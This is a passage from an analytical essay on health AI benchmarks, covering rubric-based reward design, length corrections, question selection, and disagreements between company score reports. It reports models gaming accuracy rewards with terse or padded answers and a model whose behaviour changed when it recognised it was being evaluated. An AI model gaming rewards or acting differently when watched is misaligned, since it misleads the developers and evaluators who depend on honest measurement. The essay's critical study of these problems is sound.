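A lenient grader could undermine the grouped reward as well. The most common grader error in the Scale AI experiment was treating a partly met criterion as fully met, and grouping combines about eight criteria into one requirement with many parts. When the ProRubric researchers edited answers so that they partly met a criterion, the grouped reward rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the sum. The difference is small, but grouping is meant to stop rewarding partial answers, and here it rewarded them more than the sum did.

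Other researchers have tried stricter rules. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), failing one essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, applies the same rule to safety-critical criteria, and models there routinely meet 10 of 11 criteria but score zero.

Such rules can leave a model with little to learn from, because training works by comparing replies to the same question. When the ProRubric researchers put all criteria into a single group, every reply received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of replies, so the model learned nothing from those sets. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule under which a criterion earns nothing if one it depends on fails. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6 on 500 HealthBench conversations with this rule and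 56.7 with a plain sum. It scored 62.9 with a softer version, which reduces the credit according to how likely the failure is. These HealthBench scores don't show whether the strict rule produced better or worse advice.

Yang and colleagues still added up the criteria, but hid a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion. On HealthBench Hard, hiding about half of the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1, but its best score barely changed (31.5 against 31.2). Over many steps, each criterion still contributes in the same proportion as before, so hiding some of them may slow the search for easy points but doesn't reduce how much those points add to the reward.

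FORK guards against two known ways of gaming a reward for accuracy. Its coverage term discourages models from writing very little. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models kept their error counts down with brief, uninformative answers. FORK's test of need discourages models from adding true but irrelevant statements. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding factual precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but judges preferred the new answers to the base model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the facts were less relevant.

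However, that test depends entirely on the rubric. A sentence that doesn't help meet any criterion gets no credit and counts as unneeded, even if it contains a warning that could save the user's life. Such a warning doesn't change the standard reward, but FORK penalises it. A model trained with FORK could learn to leave out good advice that the rubric's writers hadn't thought of.

FORK also penalizes all errors equally. In a 20-sentence reply with 80% coverage and no other faults, a sentence recommending a lethal dose lowers the reward from 0.89 to 0.87, and so does a needless reminder to drink water.

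## HealthBench Hard, HealthBench Professional and the move to harder tests

OpenAI's best models have little room left to improve on HealthBench Consensus, where their scores now differ by less than two points. OpenAI recommends a newer and harder test, HealthBench Professional, for tracking further progress. But developers usually find hard questions by choosing ones that current models fail, so scores can rise later even if the models get no better.

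### Saturation on Consensus

A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores don't show which is better. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes several general AI benchmarks that are saturated. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, replaced three of them in its index.

Scores on HealthBench Consensus have also levelled off. OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 scored between 94.4 and 96.3 after the correction for length. GPT-5 scored 95.6 and Astra 95.5. GPT-5.4 scored highest, although it did clearly worse than GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard.

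These models may already have reached the highest score the test allows. If the grader wrongly rejects four in every hundred correct replies, a perfect model scores 96. The average score doesn't show whether the missing points are grader errors or real failures, such as not telling a patient with an emergency to go to hospital.

Saturation also hides differences between models that other tests reveal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with the model that replaced it in ChatGPT, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column gives the gain as a share of the points that the older model had missed:

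| Test (length-adjusted) | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Gain | Share of missed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 | 0.8 | 15% |
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 | 3.6 | 7% |
| Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 | 8.5 | 11% |
| Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 | 15.6 | 25% |

The new model closed a larger share of the gap to a perfect score on Consensus than on the full test, but the gain on Consensus was only 0.8 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. To tell whether its next model is better, a developer therefore needs questions that its current models get wrong.

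### How choosing hard questions creates later gains

The simplest way to find hard questions is to run some models on a large set and keep the questions they fail. OpenAI made HealthBench Hard in roughly this way. But a model may score low on a question either because the question is hard for it or by chance, because it wrote a worse reply than usual or the grader missed something.

An invented example shows how much luck can matter. Suppose a model answers 5,000 questions. Its true score on a question is the average it would get over many attempts. These true scores average 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Each measured score also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 15. The measured scores are then more spread out than the true ones:

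spread of measured scores = √(15² + 15²) = 21.2

The developer keeps the worst fifth. In a bell-shaped distribution, the lowest fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean:

first average = 50 − 1.4 × 21.2 ≈ 20

Difficulty and noise contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the 30-point shortfall is real and half is bad luck. When the same model answers the same questions again, the bad luck doesn't repeat:

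average on a rerun = 50 − 0.5 × 1.4 × 21.2 ≈ 35

The score has risen by 15 points with no change in the model because of regression to the mean, which also made the penalised hospitals in the Medicare programme look better. A company that published the score of 20 and then tested a new model of the same quality could announce a large improvement.

The developer can take two easy precautions. It can rerun the old model before publishing its score, which removes the effect from later comparisons. It can also choose questions by their average score over several attempts. With four attempts per question, the first average would be about 26 and the rerun about 31, so the false gain would shrink to 5 points.

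Neither precaution removes the advantage a new model can get from having different weaknesses. If it is as good overall as the old model and their true scores have a correlation of 0.8 (1 would mean the same strengths and weaknesses), it will average about 38 on the old model's original worst fifth of questions, 3 points more than the old model on its rerun. The gap remains after a rerun because those questions were hard for the old model in particular.

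OpenAI's o3 scored 32 on HealthBench Hard at the benchmark's launch and 31.6 three months later, which shows no sign of the simple rebound. Probably the launch figure came from a fresh run, or OpenAI averaged over enough replies when it chose the conversations. GPT-5's much higher score at its own launch was therefore not just a recovery from chance low scores by o3, though GPT-5 may have gained a little from having different weaknesses.

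### Muse Spark's lead on HealthBench Hard

Meta took the lead on Hard in April 2026 with Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026) reports that Meta compiled a clinical training dataset with more than 1,000 physicians, about four times as many as worked on HealthBench. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark scored 42.8 in Meta's tests and GPT-5.4 came second with 40.1. Lushbinary's *How to Use Muse Spark AI for Your Healthcare App or Website* gives 20.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20.3 for xAI's Grok 4.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.8.

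Training on a dataset like this can make a model better at medicine, better at writing the kind of reply that physicians' criteria reward, or both, and a higher score doesn't show which happened.

Muse Spark's 2.7-point lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance or to longer answers. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that Meta ran each question once. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error of a score is about one point, so a 2.7-point difference is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. At OpenAI's rate for Hard, the lead would disappear if Muse Spark's answers were about 350 characters longer than GPT-5.4's, and Meta's note doesn't give answer lengths.

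Muse Spark also often mentions being evaluated when it works on public benchmarks, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta found evidence that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly those with public materials. These evaluations tested safety and behaviour and did not include HealthBench. But HealthBench is also public, and a model that recognised it could answer more carefully or more fully than it would answer an ordinary user.

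Meta reports a score of 40.1 for GPT-5.4 on Hard, but OpenAI's own raw score for the same model is 30.3. For competitors' models, Meta reports the higher of the company's published score and Meta's own rerun. OpenAI published the 30.3 on 23 April, two weeks after Muse Spark's launch, so Meta couldn't have used it. The 40.1 must be either an earlier OpenAI score or Meta's rerun, and the note doesn't specify which.

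If it was Meta's rerun, the set-up differed from OpenAI's. Meta used GPT-5.4's highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's original public scoring code and GPT-4.1 as the grader. OpenAI used an updated implementation in April, and GPT-5.4's answers on Hard averaged only 2,161 characters.

Either way, length and scoring code are enough to explain the gap. On the full test, GPT-5.4's average answer was 1,036 characters shorter in April than in March. If its answers on Hard shrank by the same amount, OpenAI's rate of 3.92 points per 500 characters would account for 8.1 of the 9.8 points. The other 1.7 points are less than GPT-5.2 seems to have lost on the full test because of the new implementation. This is only an estimate, since no one has published the length of the answers that scored 40.1.

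Meta's rule favors competitors, and it made Muse Spark's lead smaller than it would have been against the score of 30.3. Still, one model's scores under two reasonable set-ups differ by more than three times Muse Spark's lead.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The test's 525 conversations, written by physicians, cover consultations about patients, documentation and medical research. As in HealthBench, a language model grades each reply against a rubric.

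OpenAI deliberately made the test hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the conversations come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also raised, by a factor of about 3.5, the share of conversations that were most difficult for its own recent models.

Including a larger share of difficult conversations lowers the scores without making any model worse. Suppose a model scores 30 on difficult conversations and 65 on the rest. If a tenth of the conversations are difficult, its average is 61.5. If 35% are difficult, the average is about 53. A score near 50 on HealthBench Professional therefore doesn't mean that a model does half of a clinician's ordinary work badly.

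The first results, corrected for length, were:

| Who answered | Score | Compared with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

Most of these differences are small. If scores vary between conversations about as much as they do on HealthBench, the standard error with 525 conversations is about 1.4 points. That would effectively tie GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the physicians.

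GPT-5.4 scored 10.9 points higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search millions of medical papers, than it did on its own. This was the largest difference at the top of the table, bigger than the differences between GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web. Their score here was much closer to the models' than on the original HealthBench, where physicians working without AI scored 13. The tests differ too much to attribute the change to more time, but the new result supports the suspicion that the 13 was partly due to short replies rather than bad medicine.

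The comparison with physicians also has two opposing biases. OpenAI picked extra conversations because they were hard for its models, not because they were hard for doctors, which favours the physicians. But a rubric that rewards thorough written replies suits a language model better than a doctor. Either bias could be larger, so GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead is weak evidence that it outperforms doctors at these tasks.

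### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

On HealthBench Professional, unlike the older tests, OpenAI's models have improved a great deal. Here are its main models, with their adjusted scores on Hard for comparison:

| Model | Professional, raw | Characters | Professional, adjusted | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 | 34.3 |
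| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 36.6 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September, gives Astra 63.4. The 64.7 comes from the corrected run of 22 September.

Astra scores 18.5 points higher than GPT-5 after the correction for length and 17.2 points higher before it. On Hard, Astra's lead of 1.9 points depends entirely on the correction. On Professional, it meets more of the criteria in slightly shorter answers, so no plausible length penalty would remove the gain. (The penalty is also milder on Professional, at 1.47 points per 500 characters.)

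Regression to the mean probably explains only a little of the 16.6-point gain from GPT-5.4 to Astra. OpenAI chose some of the conversations because its recent models had failed them, which lowers those models' scores and, to a lesser extent, later models' scores. In the invented example, a new model with different weaknesses gained only 3 points this way, even though the developer selected more harshly, keeping only the worst fifth. Chance could also have lowered GPT-5.4's score if OpenAI used the same replies to choose the conversations and to score the model. But that would inflate only the first comparison with a new model, and scores kept rising from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to Astra.

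The possibility that OpenAI's models were fitted to the new test is harder to dismiss. OpenAI wrote HealthBench Professional and published it in April, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The conversations could have leaked into the training data, or OpenAI could have trained on similar requests from clinicians with similar rubrics. OpenAI says that in its internal evaluations, gains on Professional have been "much more predictive" of gains on other held-out tests than gains on the older versions of HealthBench. That is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI doesn't name the other tests or publish the results. If those tests also use rubrics written by the same physicians, they would reward the same habits.

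Other companies' models have improved too. In OpenAI's comparisons, Anthropic's best score rose from 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, and Google's from 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic didn't write the test, and OpenAI had no reason to inflate Claude's scores, so these gains make it less likely that the progress is limited to OpenAI's way of writing answers. They don't rule out fitting to the test, since Claude Opus 5, which scored 56.4, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, a month after the test became public.

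### Two companies' figures for one Claude model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a raw score of 73.4 on HealthBench Professional, but OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists Claude Opus 5 at 56.4. A reader who compares Anthropic's figure with Astra's 64.7 will conclude that Claude is almost 9 points ahead, although Claude is behind Astra in OpenAI's table.

Most of the discrepancy is the correction for length. Anthropic also reports a length-adjusted score of 59.8, so the correction accounts for 13.6 of the 17 points. Anthropic's text doesn't state the average answer length, but the formula implies it:

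average length = 2,000 + 500 × (73.4 − 59.8) ÷ 1.47 ≈ 6,600 characters

Claude Opus 5's answers average about 1,100 words, twice Astra's average. Claude leads Astra by 5.2 points before the length correction and trails by 4.9 after it. Which model a clinician should prefer depends on whether the extra 3,400 characters contain anything useful, which neither figure measures. OpenAI's linear penalty may also deduct too many points from answers this long.

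The most likely cause of the remaining 3.4-point gap between Anthropic's 59.8 and OpenAI's 56.4 is the grader. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI used GPT-5.4, which it describes as the intended procedure. Anthropic notes that changing the grader on DRACO, a test of research reports that also uses experts' rubrics, can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking.

OpenAI also used "unclipped" scores, meaning it didn't raise negative scores to zero. Three replies that score 80, 60 and −20 average 40, or about 47 if the negative score counts as zero. Anthropic doesn't say whether it clipped scores. It ran the model five times at maximum effort and averaged the results, whereas OpenAI's table reports the best score at any effort level. Reporting the best score should raise OpenAI's figure for Claude, so it can't explain why that figure is lower than Anthropic's.

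The public leaderboard LLM Stats lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0 on HealthBench Professional, using Anthropic's figure, while OpenAI reports 60.9, a difference of 5.1 points. The 66.0 is not labeled as raw or length-adjusted. If it is raw, an average answer length of about 3,700 characters would explain the whole difference without any disagreement about quality. According to LLM Reference, another leaderboard, OpenAI's scores on this test are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards.

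With some Claude models, it isn't certain which model wrote the answers. Fable 5 is a version of Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside organisations tested Fable 5, it refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. When OpenAI tested the later Fable 5.1, it used replies from Claude Opus 5 for requests that Anthropic's service refused. Fable 5.1's score of 58.1 is therefore partly a score for Opus 5, and the drop from Fable 5's 60.9 doesn't show that the newer model is worse at medicine.

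The best way to compare companies on HealthBench Professional is to use a single table in which one organisation ran every model with the same grader and length rule. OpenAI's launch table comes closest to this, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic's card is just as useful for comparing Claude models with each other. Claude Opus 5's raw score on that card is 13.1 points above Opus 4.8's, though longer answers may account for some of the difference.

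### Why the gaps between companies shrank

In Meta's table for HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.4 scored about twice as high as Gemini and Grok and nearly three times as high as Claude. Two weeks later, on HealthBench Professional, most of the difference had gone:

| Model | Hard (Meta's table) | Behind GPT-5.4 | Professional (OpenAI's table) | Behind GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.1 | | 48.1 | |
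| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.6 | 19.5 | 43.8 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4.2 | 20.3 | 19.8 | 36.1 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.7 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 47.0 | 1.1 |

The less charitable explanation is that OpenAI had fitted its models to HealthBench, so its lead vanished on new questions. OpenAI had the benchmark longest, and its physicians' preferences may have shaped both the criteria and the models. Some earlier results also suggest that low scores on Hard have a lot to do with unfamiliarity with what the graders look for. Zhang and colleagues, for example, raised the Hard scores of Gemini and GPT-5.4 models just by giving them a list of checks and a chance to revise. Meta's Muse Spark fits this explanation too, since it reached first place soon after Meta invested in physicians' data.

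But other differences between the two tables could shrink the gaps without any fitting. One such difference is that one table has Claude Opus 4.6 and the other has the newer Opus 4.7. Claude's weakness on Hard also didn't last. By the summer, the KMed-31B developers reported almost identical raw scores on Hard for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A version change can't explain Gemini's result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both tables.

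The choice of GPT-5.4 score matters more for Gemini, whose deficit on Hard falls from 19.5 points to 9.7 if OpenAI's 30.3 replaces the 40.1. The two scores then come from different set-ups, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that about half of the original gap could depend on how GPT-5.4 answered and how the code scored its answers. Meta's figures are also not corrected for length, while the Professional scores are, so a model that writes long answers keeps an advantage in the first table that it partly loses in the second.

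The selection of questions would also shrink OpenAI's lead. In the invented example, OpenAI's model could average 50 over all questions and a competitor's 44, with a correlation of 0.6 between their true scores. On the fifth of questions where OpenAI's model did worst, its rerun average and the competitor's average would then both be 35, which erases the six-point lead. OpenAI's actual selection was milder, so the real effect should be smaller, but in the same direction. HealthBench Hard would put OpenAI at the same disadvantage only if OpenAI had chosen those questions mainly by its own models' failures.

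The tasks also differ, and the results for OpenAI's own models show that this affects scores. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the length-adjusted score fell by 3.2 points on Hard and rose by 5.6 on Professional, although both tests use rubrics. HealthBench gives many points for asking a user about missing facts, and GPT-5.4 did this less often than its predecessor. A clinician who asks for a discharge summary has usually supplied the facts already. Claude and Gemini could do badly on tasks that reward asking for facts and well on tasks that supply them, even if nobody had trained for either test.

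Together, these explanations could account for Gemini's gap shrinking from 19.5 points to 4.3. Fitting may still have contributed, especially to OpenAI's early lead on Hard, but the shrinking gaps are not good evidence of it. Grok stayed 12 points behind on the new test, so a low score on Hard wasn't always just a matter of style.

OpenAI could separate two of the explanations fairly easily by publishing every model's score on a random sample from the original pool of conversations for HealthBench Professional, before it added extra difficult ones. If selection hid OpenAI's lead, GPT-5.4 should pull ahead of Claude and Gemini on that sample. If its lead on Hard came mostly from fitting to HealthBench, the three models should have similar scores.

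## Checks on health answers from outside the benchmark

If models have become better at answering health questions since 2025, people who never use HealthBench should be able to notice. To measure that gain, a study has to give the same test to an older model and to one released after HealthBench became public in May 2025, and very few studies do.

### OpenAI's physician panel and live error rate

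OpenAI has published its own comparisons of newer models with older ones. In June 2026 it released two results for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model for free ChatGPT users. For the first, physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations. They had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with those of GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all.

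The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and the older models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. It also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for facts it needed. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, the older models included GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, a year before HealthBench.

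Doctors' ratings are better evidence than a rubric score in one important way, because a doctor can object to a mistake that nobody listed in advance. But four of the five qualities the panel rated are also HealthBench categories, and a doctor who rates completeness separately will give a long answer credit for completeness. OpenAI doesn't report which answer the panel preferred overall, how long the answers were, whether the panel knew which ones came from a model, or whether the panel's members belonged to the physician network that helps shape ChatGPT's answers.

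The second result comes from live use, where automatic monitors check ChatGPT's health answers for possible factual problems. The share of answers with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. This result is more interesting than the first because the questions come from real users and no model can have memorised them. Padding an answer can't lower the rate either. Shorter answers probably don't explain the fall, because GPT-5.5 Instant's HealthBench answers were about 200 characters longer than those of GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced.

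OpenAI doesn't give the rate of flagged answers before or after the 71% fall. If the monitors used to flag 1% of answers, they now flag 0.29%, or 2.9 million in every billion. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitors are right, or whether anything else changed in those two months, such as the mix of questions or how often ChatGPT searched the web. The fall is far larger than the 3% reduction in the GPT-5.5 system card, though that figure is for a different model and different conversations.

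Outsiders can check very little of this. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI has not published any of the results for outside review. Other researchers could test the first result by asking their own doctors to compare old and new models on new questions, but only OpenAI can test the second.

### Emergency advice under different answer formats

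ChatGPT looked much worse in the best-known independent test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. The team, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

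In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health understated the urgency, telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI had reported a failure rate of 0.4% for GPT-5 thinking on HealthBench's conversations about urgent situations.

The 52% comes from only two illnesses, each described with and without test results. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. It was also overcautious, telling patients to see a doctor in 65% of responses about complaints they could have watched at home.

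Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the headline figure depends on the format of the test questions. The original instructions told the model to answer with a single letter and not to ask for more information. The Australian team ran the same 60 case descriptions on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released after HealthBench. It also had the cases rewritten in words a patient might use and let the models answer freely. Two language models then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

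| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all cases (%) | Emergencies rated too low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's own words | One of four letters | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

In every emergency counted as an error in the last row, the model had advised seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin) now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The converting models scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours". When the models that gave this advice had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

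The format can also change the result in the opposite direction. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option.

About 60% of the free-text answers were conditional in this way. HealthBench can reward such answers, as in the earlier example of the feverish baby, so the same answer can earn points on HealthBench and count as a missed emergency in a triage test. Whether the advice is good depends partly on whether the patient owns a ketone meter and acts on the reading.

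The replication doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, because the team couldn't test the product itself. It does provide a useful comparison with HealthBench, since three of its models also appear in Meta's table of HealthBench Hard scores:

| Model | HealthBench Hard (Meta's table) | Triage, original format (%) | Triage, patient's words and free text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.1 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
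| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.6 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 85.8 | 76.7 |

The large gaps between models on HealthBench Hard do not appear in the triage test. Claude, which came last on Hard, did best in one triage format and worst in the other. With only 60 cases, these differences could be chance. The test may also be unable to tell good models apart. A doctor who reviewed 15 contested answers agreed with the test's range of acceptable triage levels on only six, so a model with excellent judgement might not score much above 80% either.

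A blinded comparison on questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found clearer differences. Among 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Slightly different models from the same three companies finished in the same order on HealthBench Professional, which mildly supports using it to compare companies. But none of these triage studies ran the same test on an older model from the same company, so they can't show whether emergency advice has improved.

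### Mental health conversations

An average over 5,000 conversations can also hide how a model does in one field. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. About 89 of them (26.8%) concern postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) suicidal crisis, five (1.5%) eating disorders and three (0.9%) psychosis.

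The analysis compared mental health scores with overall scores on a sample of 500 conversations. The differences ranged from −0.034 to +0.047 across the systems tested. These are small, and sampling noise could account for much of them. Flathers and colleagues found a similarly close match for GPT-4.1, which scored 0.483 on their mental health subset and 0.48 on the full test in OpenAI's published result.

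A reader would therefore learn little from a separate mental health average beyond what the overall score shows. The uneven mix of topics matters more. If scores vary from one conversation to the next as much as they do across HealthBench, a score on 15 conversations has a standard error of about 0.08, and three conversations on psychosis are too few to draw any conclusion about a model. A developer could raise a model's mental health score considerably by improving only its answers on postpartum depression.

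It is also uncertain which conversations belong to the field. Flathers and colleagues counted 610, nearly twice as many, after clinicians reviewed borderline cases and some that the first automated screening had missed. Their count included topics such as sleep and dementia. Even so, they found only 19 conversations mainly about suicide or self-harm, compared with 112 about mental health around childbirth. More generally, *Dissecting HealthBench* finds that the benchmark's mix of diseases doesn't match how common those diseases are in medical practice and is closer to what people might ask a chatbot about.

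The Mount Sinai test found that ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis-line banner inconsistently. In one case, a 27-year-old reports having thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood results. Across 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four. HealthBench has few conversations about suicide, but adding more wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the benchmark scores the model's reply and the banner is part of the app around it.

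Flathers and colleagues also found that the newest models from three companies scored below their predecessors on mental health. Kimi K3 scored 0.568 against 0.627 for K2.6, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 against 0.620 for Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.610 against 0.624 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that mental health conversations don't automatically improve as general ability rises. For OpenAI's models, though, answer length is a simpler explanation. On the full HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about 550 characters shorter than GPT-5.5's. Under OpenAI's length correction, that difference corresponds to 3.3 points, which is more than the 1.4 points GPT-5.6 Sol lost on mental health.

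### Agreement with other medical tests

A model that has really improved at medicine should also score higher on tests that other people built. NOHARM is a good test for this because it scores the possible harm of a recommendation. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases from real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. They altered details that could identify patients and added 1,000 variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice. Specialists and other physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A grader checks which of these actions a model recommends, and a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

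Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have been severely harmful in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test.

If leaving things out is the main way that AI advice can hurt patients, HealthBench is right to reward completeness heavily. But the NOHARM figure probably overstates the problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. They also set out to judge each answer as a complete consultation, which is more than most ChatGPT users ask for.

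NOHARM is also better protected against contamination. Its developers released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how contamination would affect scores, they trained a small model on the public cases. It scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated showed that pattern. HealthBench has no private portion, so nobody can run this check on it.

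No published study seems to correlate HealthBench scores with NOHARM scores across many models. A November 2026 press release from Medscape, a medical information company, reports scores on both for one model, its own Clarus. Clarus scored 85.0 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 69.2 for the best published competitor, and 88.6 on the second version of NOHARM, compared with 86.2 for the best competitor. Its lead was 15.8 points on HealthBench Professional and 2.4 on NOHARM. Clarus had less room to pull ahead on NOHARM, but its lead there was also smaller as a share of the points the best competitor missed, at about 17% compared with 51%. Medscape doesn't say whether its HealthBench figure includes the length correction, which could explain some of the difference.

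*Medmarks* gives results for ten leading models on both questions with checkable answers and open-ended tasks, which include HealthBench. The two rankings correlate at only about 0.24. Gemini 3 Pro Preview comes first of the ten on checkable answers and eighth on open-ended tasks, while Baichuan-M3 comes seventh and third respectively. The correlation would probably be higher if weak models were included, since they would do badly on both. But among strong models, results on checkable answers can't confirm or refute a gain on HealthBench, because the two kinds of test reward different things.

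Stanford's MedHELM would be a natural third comparison because it covers a wide range of clinical work. According to *Medmarks*, most of MedHELM's data are private, so other groups can't repeat its tests. No comparison of its rankings with HealthBench's appears to have been published.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.70 between HealthBench scores and a measure of clinical safety, the strongest of the benchmarks it compared. But it calculated this from only three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3. With three data points, two unrelated measures will show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about half the time.

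### From a good reply to a better outcome

A good reply helps someone only if they have given the relevant facts, understand the advice and act on it, and the advice then improves their health. A higher rubric score is mainly evidence of a better reply.

Evidence suggests that models are weaker at gathering facts than their HealthBench scores imply. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and eight experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the strongest medical model in the study, and experts scored 37 points higher. On HealthBench, however, Baichuan-M2 beat o3, and both scored far above physicians writing without AI.

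The best models matched or beat the experts on expressed empathy and diagnostic rigour, but the experts conducted more focused interviews. A model can therefore write better answers than a doctor when it is given the facts, yet be worse at gathering them in an interview.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read a description of a patient, then decided what care the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. The Oxford-led team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models predate HealthBench's release and the study can't test the gains since then. It can still show how much of a model's medical knowledge is lost when real people use it to make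 decisions.

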